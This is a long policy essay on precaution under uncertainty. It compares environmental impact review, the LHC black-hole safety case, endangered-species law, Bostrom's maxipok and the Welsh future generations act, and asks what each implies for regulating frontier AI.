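Officials often cannot predict the effects they are supposed to study. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, issued a rule for such cases. If an agency could not obtain important information, or could obtain it only at an exorbitant price, it had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it still wanted to go ahead, it had to describe the worst case and indicate how likely that was.

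Project sponsors disliked the rule, and the Council soon began to weaken it. Yost (1983), in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, defended it as a simple requirement for rare but important circumstances. The Council on Environmental Quality (1985) replied, in effect, that courts were using the rule to push agencies beyond the "rule of reason", which requires them to study only what a reasonable person would consider. A search for the worst case has no natural end, since someone can always add another accident to the scenario.

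The Council on Environmental Quality's replacement rule (1986) required agencies to state what information was missing, explain its relevance, summarize the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the effects using methods that scientists generally accept. Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, but only if the analysis rested on credible evidence and not on "pure conjecture". The Pfizer court similarly refused to let European authorities act on a purely hypothetical risk.

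The Ninth Circuit kept requiring worst-case analysis after the Council dropped it. *Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) described the conflict shortly before the Supreme Court resolved it in the Council's favour.

The 1978 rule would probably have required a statement on the collider to describe the end of the world and how improbable it was. The 1986 rule would have let the agency leave that out if it judged the black-hole scenario to be conjecture. The 1986 rule is better for a mature technology, because engineers have records of what goes wrong, but it works less well for a new one, because nobody has had time to gather credible evidence. An agency assessing a far more capable AI model could call loss of control conjecture until shortly before it happened. Requiring a worst-case description is a small burden by comparison, as long as readers don't mistake it for a forecast.

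The United States narrowed environmental review in 2025. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a planned railway to carry crude oil out of Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what their impact statements cover. It also ruled that the agency did not have to study the oil wells and refineries at either end of the line, because those were separate projects. The same year, the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its NEPA regulations, including the 1986 test for catastrophes, and left each agency to set its own procedures within the statute.

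NEPA was never likely to apply to frontier AI, because it covers federal actions and a company that trains a model with its own money takes none. If the company's data centre needs a federal permit, officials may have to study the building's use of water and power. But after *Seven County*, they could probably leave out the effects of what the models do later by treating it as a separate project.

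### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

CERN had studied the dangers without a court order. A group of scientists reported in 2003 that the collisions were safe. A second group updated that report in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), which found no basis for concern. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, a body of outside scientists that advises the CERN Council, endorsed the update, according to CERN's *Safety of the LHC*.

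The physicists gave several arguments that the collider was safe. Standard theory predicts that a microscopic black hole would evaporate at once. Even if that theory were wrong, cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies for billions of years at energies as high as the collider's or higher without destroying them. Critics objected that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the planet, while one made in a head-on collision might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano replied in 2008 with evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If such black holes were dangerous, these stars would not have lasted as long as astronomers observe. Mangano later spoke of a probability below 10<sup>-40</sup>, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

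Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such a number at face value. A calculation gives the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The argument might rest on a wrong theory, a poor model of the situation or a slip in the arithmetic. If A means that the argument is sound and X that the catastrophe happens, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

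Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in ten thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in ten million. The total is about 1.01 in ten million, roughly a hundred times the reported figure, and 99 per cent of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

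The result depends heavily on the risk assumed if the argument fails, which is the number people know least about. The table keeps the other two numbers fixed and multiplies each result by the 6.5 billion people Ord and colleagues counted as at risk.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | About 2 in a billion | 13 |
| One in ten thousand | About 1 in ten million | 660 |
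| One in a thousand | About 1 in a million | 6,500 |

For illustration, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. The expected deaths fall within that limit under the one-in-ten-thousand assumption but exceed it under the one-in-a-thousand assumption, and we can't tell from the physics which assumption is right. The death counts also leave out all future generations, to whom longtermists would give most of the weight.

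Ord and colleagues give reasons to think that a careful scientific paper has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny that the leading journals give theirs. An influential safety analysis for an earlier American collider took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each would give about a 0.3 per cent chance of error overall. That collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in its safety case, which relied partly on the Earth's survival so far. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and found that the risk was still tiny.

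Extra uncertainty could lower most risk estimates as easily as raise them, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall very little and rise a great deal. This reasoning might seem to forbid every action, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without any plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

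A second, independent argument can address this problem better than more calculation of the same kind. If two unrelated arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million, and the extra risk in the worked example falls from one in ten million to one in ten billion. The collider's safety case was strong for this reason, though its arguments shared some physics and authors and so weren't fully independent. Ord and colleagues also recommend a "red team" that tries to demonstrate the danger while a "blue team" makes an objective assessment.

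Judges could use a similar approach. Johnson proposes that they leave the physics undecided and examine whether the theory is well founded, how well the scientists did the work, and whether credulity or self-interest could have affected their work. That last test would have mattered for the collider, since nearly half the world's particle physicists were expected to work with its data.

For AI, correcting for the chance that a risk estimate is wrong makes little difference to someone who already puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent, because a small chance of error hardly changes a large number. The correction matters a great deal when a developer claims that a model's risk is negligible. Such a claim usually depends on tests, and the testers may have failed to find everything the model can do. Cosmic rays provided natural evidence that the collider was safe, but there is no similar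 evidence for AI, because minds much more capable than ours have never existed in the world's computers.

### Assessment and audit laws for AI

Lawmakers have now written several assessment duties for AI. One, in Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, is to assess effects on fundamental rights. It applies mainly to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe how they will use it, whom it could harm and how, what human oversight they will provide, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must send the results to a supervisory authority. The assessment comes long after training. The EU recently delayed the start of this duty to December 2027.

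California commissioned expert advice before it legislated. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended "trust but verify", a policy based on disclosure, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. They also argued that evidence should include modelling, simulations and adversarial tests as well as harms that have already happened, a wider standard than the "observed damage" opponents of regulation often ask for.

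California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires much of the disclosure that an impact assessment would. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new frontier model, and regularly report to the state on risks from models they use internally. They have to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

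New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents. The bill legislators first passed would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, which Bommasani and colleagues had found in earlier bills in Illinois and New York. An auditor can catch a developer that breaks its own commitments, but this is a narrower job than judging whether those commitments are good enough.

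| | Who writes the assessment | Alternatives required | Public comment required | Can stop a training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA statement, rules before 2025 | Federal agency | Yes | Yes | No, though a court can hold up a federal project until the statement is adequate |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Organization that uses the system | No | No | No |
| California, SB 53 | Developer | No | No | No |
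| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | No | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer, with an outside audit | No | No | No |

A developer could still bind itself under the state laws. If its published framework promised to halt training when a model reached some dangerous capability, and it kept training anyway, California could fine it for breaking that promise. But the fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and a developer that makes vaguer promises is less likely to be fined.

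The timing of these duties is a more basic weakness. Bommasani and colleagues stress that early design choices are hard to reverse, yet the main public documents appear when a model is ready for release. By then the developer has spent the money, and a comparison with a smaller or slower project would come too late. Environmental law has long addressed this problem by requiring the impact statement before the decision.

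### Whether assessment changes decisions

Environmental agencies have written impact statements for more than fifty years, but the evidence on what the statements achieve is weak. Studies of European practice mostly find modest changes, such as a moved road, an added noise barrier or new permit conditions. Authorities seldom refuse a project because of its assessment. These studies probably miss part of the effect, since a sponsor who expects a bad assessment may redesign or abandon a project before researchers can record the change. The studies also lack a good comparison, because governments do not choose at random which projects to assess.

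In the 1980s the political scientist Paul Culhane and two colleagues compared the predictions in 29 American impact statements with what later happened. Few predictions were clearly wrong, but many were too vague to test. AI developers who write their own risk assessments have the same incentive to be vague, and fewer outsiders can challenge them.

Delay is easier to measure, and in the 2010s a full environmental impact statement in the United States took about four and a half years on average. Frontier AI changes a great deal in that time. Requiring developers to wait that long before training a frontier model would amount to a pause. If they trained it in the meantime, the assessment would describe an obsolete system. A workable assessment for AI would have to take weeks or months, and would probably cover a planned series of models rather than each one separately.

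Delay also doesn't guarantee a different decision. In 1972 a federal court halted the Tellico Dam in Tennessee because the Tennessee Valley Authority, the government corporation building it, had not written an adequate impact statement. The Authority wrote one, the court accepted it in 1973, and construction resumed. The dam's opponents then looked for a law that would let a court forbid the project altogether.

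## The snail darter, the safe minimum standard and maxipok

In August 1973 David Etnier, a zoologist at the University of Tennessee, discovered a fish about three inches long in the part of the Little Tennessee River that the Tellico Dam would flood. It became known as the snail darter, after the snails it eats. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act that December. Section 7 requires federal agencies to ensure that their actions do not jeopardize the survival of an endangered species or destroy its critical habitat. The government listed the snail darter as endangered in 1975, and the dam's opponents sued the Tennessee Valley Authority under the act early the next year.

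When the case reached the Supreme Court, the dam was almost finished and Congress had spent more than $100 million on it. The Court still halted the project, by six votes to three, in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978). Chief Justice Warren Burger concluded that Congress had meant to end the loss of species "whatever the cost" and had considered their value incalculable, so judges could not weigh a species against money. Section 7 prohibited the damage, whereas the National Environmental Policy Act only required a study of it.

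### The committee that can let a species die out

Congress softened the prohibition within months. In November 1978 it created the Endangered Species Committee, nicknamed the "God Squad" because it can approve a project that would wipe out a species. The Congressional Research Service's *ESA "God Squad" Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) explains that the members are six senior federal officials and someone from each affected state, and that an exemption needs at least five votes. Ordinarily they may grant one only if the project has no reasonable alternative, its benefits clearly outweigh those of any course that would conserve the species, and the project matters to a region or the whole country. The agency must also have avoided committing resources irreversibly while wildlife officials were still studying the project. Before the vote, an administrative law judge takes testimony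 at a hearing that National Parks Traveler's *The God Squad* compares to a trial.

In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economic adviser, pointed out that the dam was about 95 per cent complete and its benefits still wouldn't cover the cost of finishing it. The members therefore never had to decide how much money a species is worth. The dam's supporters in Congress then added a clause to a spending bill, exempting the dam from the Endangered Species Act and any other law that would block it. President Jimmy Carter signed the bill in September, and the Authority began filling the reservoir in November.

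The snail darter survived. Biologists had moved some of the fish to another river and later found more populations elsewhere. The government took it off the endangered list in 2022. In 2025 Thomas Near, a biologist at Yale, and his colleagues concluded that it was never a separate species, only an eastern population of the stargazing darter. Congress knew none of this in 1979, so the fish's survival doesn't show that the override was safe.

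The committee has met once since 1992, on 31 March 2026, when it unanimously exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. Nilsen (2026) reports in *Trump's 'God Squad' chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf* that this was only the fourth vote in the committee's history and the first exemption on national-security grounds. The animal most at risk is the Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf and has about 50 members left. According to NRDC's *The God Squad from Hell*, the two earlier exemptions were for a dam that threatened whooping cranes and for logging in the habitat of the northern spotted owl. The government withdrew the logging exemption after lawsuits.

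An ordinary application for the Gulf would probably have failed. In 2025 federal wildlife officials found that ships serving the oil industry were likely to jeopardize the whale, but they also identified an alternative, a technology to reduce collisions. But the act also requires the committee to grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security, which the act doesn't define. The secretary, Pete Hegseth, argued that environmental lawsuits were discouraging investment in energy the country needed. Members generally said that his finding left them no choice, according to the Congressional Research Service. The committee met and approved the exemption within 15 minutes, according to Notice & Comment's *An Endangered Species Act Exemption Reveals Distrust of Process, Congress, and Courts*.

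The exemption was still in effect in late November, according to RTTNews' *Court Dismisses More Challenges To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling* (2026). A district court in Washington had just dismissed three challenges because only appeals courts may review the committee's decisions. Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for the western Gulf states, will hear a case from oil and gas interests in January 2027. The case concerns whether the committee may attach protective conditions to an exemption.

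A legal limit on AI capabilities would probably need an exemption procedure too, and governments already treat frontier AI as a matter of national security. If one official could grant exemptions on national security grounds alone, the limit might fail in the cases that most worried its drafters.

### Ciriacy-Wantrup's critical zone

The economist Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup had proposed a similar rule in *Resource Conservation* (1952), more than twenty years before the act. He was concerned with resources such as fish, forests and groundwater, which renew themselves only while enough of them remains. Below some level a resource enters what he called the critical zone, where stopping or reversing its decline becomes uneconomical. The safe minimum standard is to keep the resource out of that zone. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, say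 that for a species this means keeping enough animals and habitat to make extinction very unlikely.

Ciriacy-Wantrup compared the standard to an insurance premium, a small, certain cost that people pay to avoid a possible large loss. His student Richard Bishop applied the idea to the California condor in *Conceptual Economic Issues in Conserving the California Condor* (1972). He reported about 60 known condors, in an area where companies wanted to extract oil and phosphate and Los Angeles was spreading over the grazing land where the birds fed. Nobody could put a price on the condor's future value, so Bishop proposed estimating the cost of saving it instead.

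That cost is smaller than it first appears. If a mine in the condor's habitat could produce phosphate for $80 million and a mine elsewhere could produce the same amount for $100 million, leaving the habitat alone costs society $20 million, because people still get their phosphate. Some of the measures that protect condors also protect watersheds and clean air, so only part of their cost should be attributed to protecting condors. The same method would help to estimate what society loses by restricting AI. If a specialized biology model could find a new drug almost as quickly as a far more capable general model, holding back the general model would lose society the extra time and money spent finding the drug, but not the value of the drug itself.

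Ciriacy-Wantrup thought the premium would usually be small if people acted early. Acting late can be expensive, as it was with the condor, which was already deep in the critical zone when biologists began a breeding programme. Only 22 condors were left in 1982, and by 1987 biologists had captured every wild bird for the programme. It worked, and several hundred condors are alive today.

In 1978 Bishop restated the standard as a rule to avoid extinction unless the social cost is unacceptably large. The Supreme Court read Section 7 as having no such exception, but Congress added one to the act the same year by creating a committee that could grant exemptions.

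### Two games with opposite answers

Bishop defended his rule with a game against nature, in which a person chooses an action without knowing the probabilities of what nature will do. Suppose a new disease may break out, and a plant close to extinction would cure it. Preserving the plant costs C. If the disease breaks out and the plant is gone, society loses L.

| | No outbreak | Outbreak | Largest possible loss |
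|---|---|---|---|
| Let the plant die out | 0 | L | L |
| Preserve the plant | C | C | C |

The minimax rule is to choose the action whose largest possible loss is smallest. It favours preservation whenever the cost of preserving, C, is less than the possible loss, L. Under this rule, society should pay $10 million to guard against a possible loss of $1 billion.

Richard Ready and Bishop himself undermined this argument in 1991 by changing what was uncertain. In their second game, people already have the disease, and it is uncertain whether the plant contains a cure.

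| | The plant has no cure | The plant has a cure | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the plant die out | L | L | L |
| Preserve the plant | L + C | C | L + C |

The worst case is now paying for preservation and finding no cure. Minimax therefore favours extinction whenever preservation costs anything, even if it costs a dollar and the disease kills millions. The second game is just as plausible as the first, since people rarely know which diseases will spread or which plants will cure them. Ready and Bishop concluded that game theory alone could not justify the safe minimum standard.

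Minimax regret, the rule that favoured treating Hansson's lake, does better. In both games, preserving a plant that turns out to be useless wastes C, and losing a useful one costs L − C more than preserving it would have. The rule therefore favours preservation in both whenever L is more than twice C. The economist Dennis Palmini used this argument to defend the safe minimum standard in 1999. But someone still has to put a value on L, which could be almost anything for an unstudied species. Bishop and Scott raise the same problem for minimax, which would have society pay up to one dollar less than the worst conceivable loss.

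Many economists would avoid these games and assign probabilities instead. When nothing is known, one traditional method is to treat all possibilities as equally likely. Bishop and Scott test it on an imaginary dam that may cool a river too much for a fish to breed. If the possibilities are extinction and survival, extinction has a probability of one half. But the fish could survive in two ways: the water may stay warm enough, or silt may create a new breeding ground downstream. Counting these separately cuts the probability of extinction to one third, without any new information about the river. AI forecasters face a similar problem, because listing five ways for AI to go well and one way for it to go badly does not show that disaster is unlikely.

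The size of L is also disputed. David Simpson and Amy Craft estimated in 1996 that one more species was worth about $33,000 to drug research, and that losing a quarter of all species would cost $111 billion, about 0.01 per cent of the world's projected output. If they are right, most species are not worth much insurance. Bishop and Scott reply that the estimate leaves out farming, energy and the natural systems that support life, and assumes that one drug can easily replace another. The estimate also discounts future losses by 3 per cent a year, so a dollar lost a century from now counts as about five cents.

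Bishop and Scott defend the standard more on grounds of fairness than of game theory. They argue that people alive today are trustees for later generations, and American law requires trustees to be more careful with other people's property than with their own. They also recommend a modest version that needs no theory of choice under uncertainty. Economists would first assume that society will keep every species, then calculate the "price tag" and let politicians decide whether to pay it. For Tellico in 1979 the price was negative, because finishing the dam would have lost money even if the fish had not existed.

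### The fish of the Colorado and the Virgin River

Robert Berrens, David Brookshire and their co-authors examined how the rule works in practice in a 1998 article in *Land Economics*, using critical habitats for endangered fish in the Colorado River basin and the smaller Virgin River basin as cases. The Endangered Species Act allows officials to leave an area out of a critical habitat if the benefits of excluding it outweigh those of including it, unless the exclusion would cause extinction. This comes close to Bishop's rule, except that under the Act cost can justify shrinking the protected area but not losing the species.

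Economists projected output and jobs in each region with and without the changes in water use and dam operation that the fish needed. In both basins the projected losses were a tiny share of the regional economy, too small to justify leaving any area out. These results support Ciriacy-Wantrup's belief that the premium is usually low, although they come from models of only two river basins.

Small regional totals can also hide large local losses. An irrigation district that loses its water may be ruined while the economy of seven states hardly changes. Bishop and Scott argue that losing species could be serious even if it barely affects the world economy, just as an earthquake can devastate one region without noticeably affecting world output. The earthquake comparison applies equally to the people who pay for conservation.

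Applying the standard to frontier AI would require deciding what to conserve. The most natural candidate is people's ability to correct or switch off the systems they depend on. The critical zone would begin where regaining control had become prohibitively expensive, for example because hospitals and power grids could no longer run without those systems. Ciriacy-Wantrup's advice to act early would apply, because designing a manual backup is cheaper before a hospital depends on AI than afterwards. Human control would be harder to monitor than a condor population, which biologists can count, because there is no agreed way to measure how much control people have left.

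### Bostrom's arithmetic

Maxipok protects something much larger than a species. Bostrom set out the case for it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), with a deliberately low estimate of how many people might live in the future. If a billion people can live on the Earth at any time, for a billion years, and each lives for a century, the total is

10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> ÷ 100 = 10<sup>16</sup> lives

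Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point (10<sup>−8</sup>), a change far too small for anyone to detect, would therefore save a hundred million (10<sup>8</sup>) lives in expectation. If humanity settles other planets or creates digital minds, the expected number of lives saved becomes vastly larger.

This argument assumes that a life in the distant future counts as much as one today, that preventing someone's existence is a loss comparable to a death, and that tiny probabilities should be taken at face value. Many people reject at least one of these assumptions. Bostrom himself called maxipok at best a rule of thumb, because people have moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe.

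Bostrom also rejected maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. Human extinction is a possible outcome of every option, since some cosmic accident could always destroy the Earth. Bostrom argued that maximin therefore implies that people should do whatever would be most enjoyable if the end were near, such as partying. Gardiner's restricted version of maximin avoids this problem by setting aside unrealistic threats, while maxipok compares how likely disaster is under each option.

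The safe minimum standard has a stopping point that maxipok lacks. Once a species is very likely to survive, the standard is met and ordinary economic considerations can guide decisions again. Maxipok sets no level at which the risk is low enough, so someone who follows it strictly will keep trying to reduce a risk of one in a million.

### A world government that makes the future worse

In an essay for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that maxipok can recommend harmful choices. In their example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but would also lock in more authoritarian rule and reduce cultural diversity, making civilization 5 per cent less valuable at every later time.

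To separate these effects, they compare an action with doing nothing useful. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The letter x marks the action and b the baseline. If a future after a catastrophe has no value, the change in expected value is

(P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>) × K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub> × (K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>)

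The first part is the gain from making survival more likely, and the second is the gain or loss from changing what survivors get. If a future without the world government is worth 100, the first part is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government lowers expected value from 99 to 95, a loss of about 4 per cent. Under maxipok, the world government is still the better choice because only the first part counts.

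Maxipok does give the right answer if the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, because the world government would then raise expected value from 90 to 95. An AI researcher who believes that superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone could therefore accept a restrictive treaty that someone with an estimate of 1 per cent should refuse, even if the two agreed on how much freedom the treaty would take away.

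Maxipok would be reliable if nearly all possible futures were either superb or almost worthless, because then only the chance of a superb future would matter. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. One argument for it is that any decent civilization would eventually discover what is best and pursue it. MacAskill and Assadi offer the counterexample of an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. He might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it so that his preferences stay the same. The value of his world could lie almost anywhere between terrible and excellent.

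Another argument for Dichotomy is that the best possible future may not be much better than a merely good one. MacAskill and Assadi describe a world of a hundred billion happy, free people with hardly any suffering, and admit that nobody would intuitively gamble it on a tiny chance of something better. If such a future is close to the best possible, survival is most of what matters. They do not think this or the other arguments are strong enough to support Dichotomy. They would have longtermists also work to influence which values and institutions become permanent, for example by preventing any one country or company from dominating advanced AI, or by making major treaties expire unless governments renew them.

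Some longtermists object that this criticism treats a heuristic as a strict principle. MacAskill and Assadi replace Bostrom's rule of thumb with the precise claim that, in the highest-stakes decisions, any action with nearly the best overall effect must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. One counterexample can refute that claim, but a rule of thumb may fail in some cases and still be the best available. Critics of the rule would therefore need to show that people would do better on average by trying to improve the future in other ways.

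Defenders of maxipok can also rely on a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most of the bad arrangements that could become permanent would destroy more than nine tenths of the future's value, so maxipok already covers them as existential catastrophes. There is also a political argument for maxipok. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should outlast them.

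The objection works as a defence of Bostrom, who offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb. It is less helpful to a government about to do something permanent. If officials already suspect that a measure would entrench authoritarian rule, they have no reason to leave the loss out of their calculation, even if they can only guess whether it is 5 per cent or 50.

### Cost and stagnation

| | Endangered Species Act since 1978 | Bishop's safe minimum standard | Bostrom's maxipok |
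|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Listed species and their critical habitat | Renewable resources that people could deplete beyond recovery | Humanity's long-term potential |
| Threshold | The project is likely to jeopardize a species or destroy its critical habitat | The edge of the critical zone | None: any cut in the probability of existential catastrophe counts |
| Can cost override it? | Yes, if the committee grants an exemption | Yes, if the social cost is unacceptably large | Not within the rule, though other moral aims may outweigh it |
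| Is permanent technological stagnation a loss? | The act doesn't address it | Yes, as part of the social cost | Yes, as an existential catastrophe |

The last row matters most for a permanent ban on advanced AI. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe even if everyone lives comfortably, because humanity would never reach most of what it could achieve. A ban that could never be lifted would therefore be one of the disasters maxipok is meant to prevent. Bostrom's idea of a sustainable trajectory also allows for continued development. Under Bishop's rule, politicians might still decide to accept the loss of advanced AI's benefits.

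A temporary halt is different. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom calculated that for someone who wants the greatest total well-being, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. On that view, a pause of a few years is worthwhile if it makes survival even slightly more likely. In his 2026 paper on timing, however, he gives far more weight to how delay harms people alive today.

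### The price of precaution

The philosopher Christian Munthe uses "price of precaution" for everything a society gives up to be careful, including delayed benefits and new risks the precautions create. Steel's efficiency test requires a regulator to give up as little as possible for a given level of safety. In *The Black Hole Challenge* (2019), Munthe objects that the test doesn't specify which level of safety to aim for, so an efficient regulator could still give up everything a society has.

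Bostrom's arithmetic shows how this might happen. Suppose a health programme saves one life per $5,000, so $1 billion saves 200,000 people. If 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are at stake, spending the money on existential risk saves more lives in expectation if it cuts the risk by more than one in 50 billion. Nobody can measure a change that small, so advocates of almost any safety project could claim to achieve it. The same reasoning applies to the next billion dollars, and to research into whether the danger is real. Munthe compares such a risk to a black hole that pulls in the time and money for everything else.

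An optimizer can answer that the first safety projects will probably be the most effective, and that a society that ruined itself to pay for safety would be worse at preventing catastrophe. The resulting limit on safety spending is still very high, because schools and hospitals would keep their budgets only as far as they helped humanity survive.

Munthe also thinks people who would spend heavily on remote catastrophes need to explain why they don't attend mass, since Pascal made a similar argument for avoiding a small chance of eternal torment. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that there is better evidence for existential risks than for any particular religion, and that he recommends only moderate efforts to study them. Munthe considers any cut-off for evidence arbitrary and asks what justifies moderation if the stakes are as large as Häggström believes. Ord and colleagues' pencil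 example partly answers this, because dangers without any plausible mechanism cancel each other out. This excludes the most far-fetched risks but doesn't limit spending on AI risks, which have plausible mechanisms.

One of Munthe's own proposals is to look for an option that is good enough. A government considering a new technology can use it at once, never use it, or spend various amounts of time and money studying it first. If one of these options is good enough, the government is justified in giving up a lot to avoid anything much riskier. Further study also becomes less urgent, because the government already has an acceptable option. For AI, that option might be to keep today's models and develop more capable ones slowly, though people with incurable diseases may not find that good enough.

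He finds it slightly more promising to keep the ideal theory and limit its application for practical reasons, much as a court closes a case before every doubt is gone. For AI, a legislature could limit in advance how much precaution may require, such as a maximum delay or share of research spending, and require a public vote to exceed that limit. The limit would be arbitrary, but people could at least see when the government had reached it. Bishop's phrase "unacceptably large" sets no specific limit, so politicians can choose one after they know which project is at stake. Tellico shows that even a clear limit may not bind them, since Congress had the dam finished after its own committee had found that stopping it would save money.

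## The Welsh future generations act and what the present owes the future

The safe minimum standard protects one resource at a time, such as a species of fish, whereas the National Assembly for Wales' *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* covers everything that people today leave to later generations. It requires public bodies to improve the country's economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being while seeking to leave future generations able to meet their own needs. The idea comes from *Our Common Future*, a 1987 UN commission report that made "sustainable development" a common term in politics.

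The act doesn't specify how much future generations will need, or how officials should add up what they are leaving them. Economists have proposed a way to add this up, based on the value of a society's capital. Longtermists want each generation to do more than pass on as much as it inherited, because they think the future could be far better than the present.

### Duties, goals and the commissioner

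The duty applies to the Welsh ministers, local councils, health boards and other public bodies, including the national museum. Each must publish objectives designed to maximize its contribution to seven goals, and must take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. The goals are a prosperous Wales, a resilient Wales, a healthier Wales, a more equal Wales, a Wales of cohesive communities, a Wales of vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language, and a globally responsible Wales. "Resilient" refers mainly to healthy ecosystems, and "prosperous" includes low carbon emissions as well as decent jobs.

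In pursuing these goals, public bodies must follow five "ways of working": balance short-term and long-term needs, try to prevent problems, consider how their objectives affect each other and those of other bodies, collaborate, and involve the people affected. But the act doesn't rank the goals, so if a new road might make Wales more prosperous and its ecosystems less healthy, two officials who both obeyed the act could reach opposite decisions about it.

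The act also created a Future Generations Commissioner, whom the ministers appoint, to advise public bodies and monitor their progress. The commissioner's strongest power, under section 20, is to review a public body, demand information from it and publish recommendations. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless it believes it has a good reason not to or decides on an alternative. It must publish its response, with reasons if it does not comply. The commissioner cannot veto a decision or fine anyone.

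### The motorway around Newport

The M4 motorway is often congested near Newport, in south-east Wales. The Welsh Government planned a 23-kilometre relief road with three lanes in each direction. It would have crossed the Gwent Levels, a historic wetland full of wildlife and drained by ditches called reens. The BBC (2019) put the cost at £1.4 billion.

The planning inspector heard evidence on 83 days in 2017 and 2018. In her *Proof of evidence*, Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed the road as inconsistent with Wales's commitment to future generations. The inspector nevertheless recommended building it, concluding that it would be at least sound value for money, and probably good value.

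In June 2019 the First Minister refused permission for the road. Drakeford (2019), in *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor around Newport*, gave two reasons and said that either would have been enough. His cabinet had decided in April that it could not afford the road alongside its other plans, so he saw no case for taking people's land for a project that nobody would build. He also gave the damage to the Levels, including permanent harm to the historic landscape, more weight than the inspector had.

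The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2019) welcomed the decision and credited the government with considering future generations. But Drakeford's letter names the act only once, to explain that refusing the road would not breach it, and lists the government's well-being objectives among the many things he considered. Neither of his reasons depends on the act. Howe's campaign may have made the refusal politically easier, but the letter contains no evidence of that.

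The decision also left the traffic jams in place. Drakeford set up a commission of transport experts to find alternatives, according to Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019). In 2020 the commission recommended new railway stations and better bus and cycle routes. Under the act's five ways of working, officials should have compared such options with the motorway before spending years on a single route.

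### The first ten years

*Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review of the act by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, found good practice in some places but no system-wide change. The year before, Wales's Auditor General had similarly found that the act was changing conversations and some daily decisions, but that some public bodies had given it little or no explicit thought. Several witnesses, including Howe, said it was hard to prove that the act had caused any particular policy. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, warned of "future-generations washing", in which officials use the act's language while working against its aims.

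Commissioners have used their section 20 review power only twice. The reviews are expensive, and the economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the commissioner's office has £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. Howe said the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get a public body to act.

Environmental groups told the committee that nobody had successfully used the act to challenge a public body's decision. Stephen Price reports a small exception in *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow*, a seaweed farm that cited the act in a successful appeal against a short-term licence. The previous Welsh Government said it had deliberately avoided giving people legally enforceable rights, because it wanted to encourage better decisions. Caer Smyth, a legal scholar at Cardiff University, thinks judges could still enforce some of the act's procedural duties,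 such as the duty to take account of the five ways of working.

The committee wants the next government to consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court. Two researchers warned the committee against going too far. Israel once had a future generations commissioner who could delay legislation, and politicians abolished the post after one term. An AI safety office with a veto might have the same problem, since the governments it obstructed could usually abolish it.

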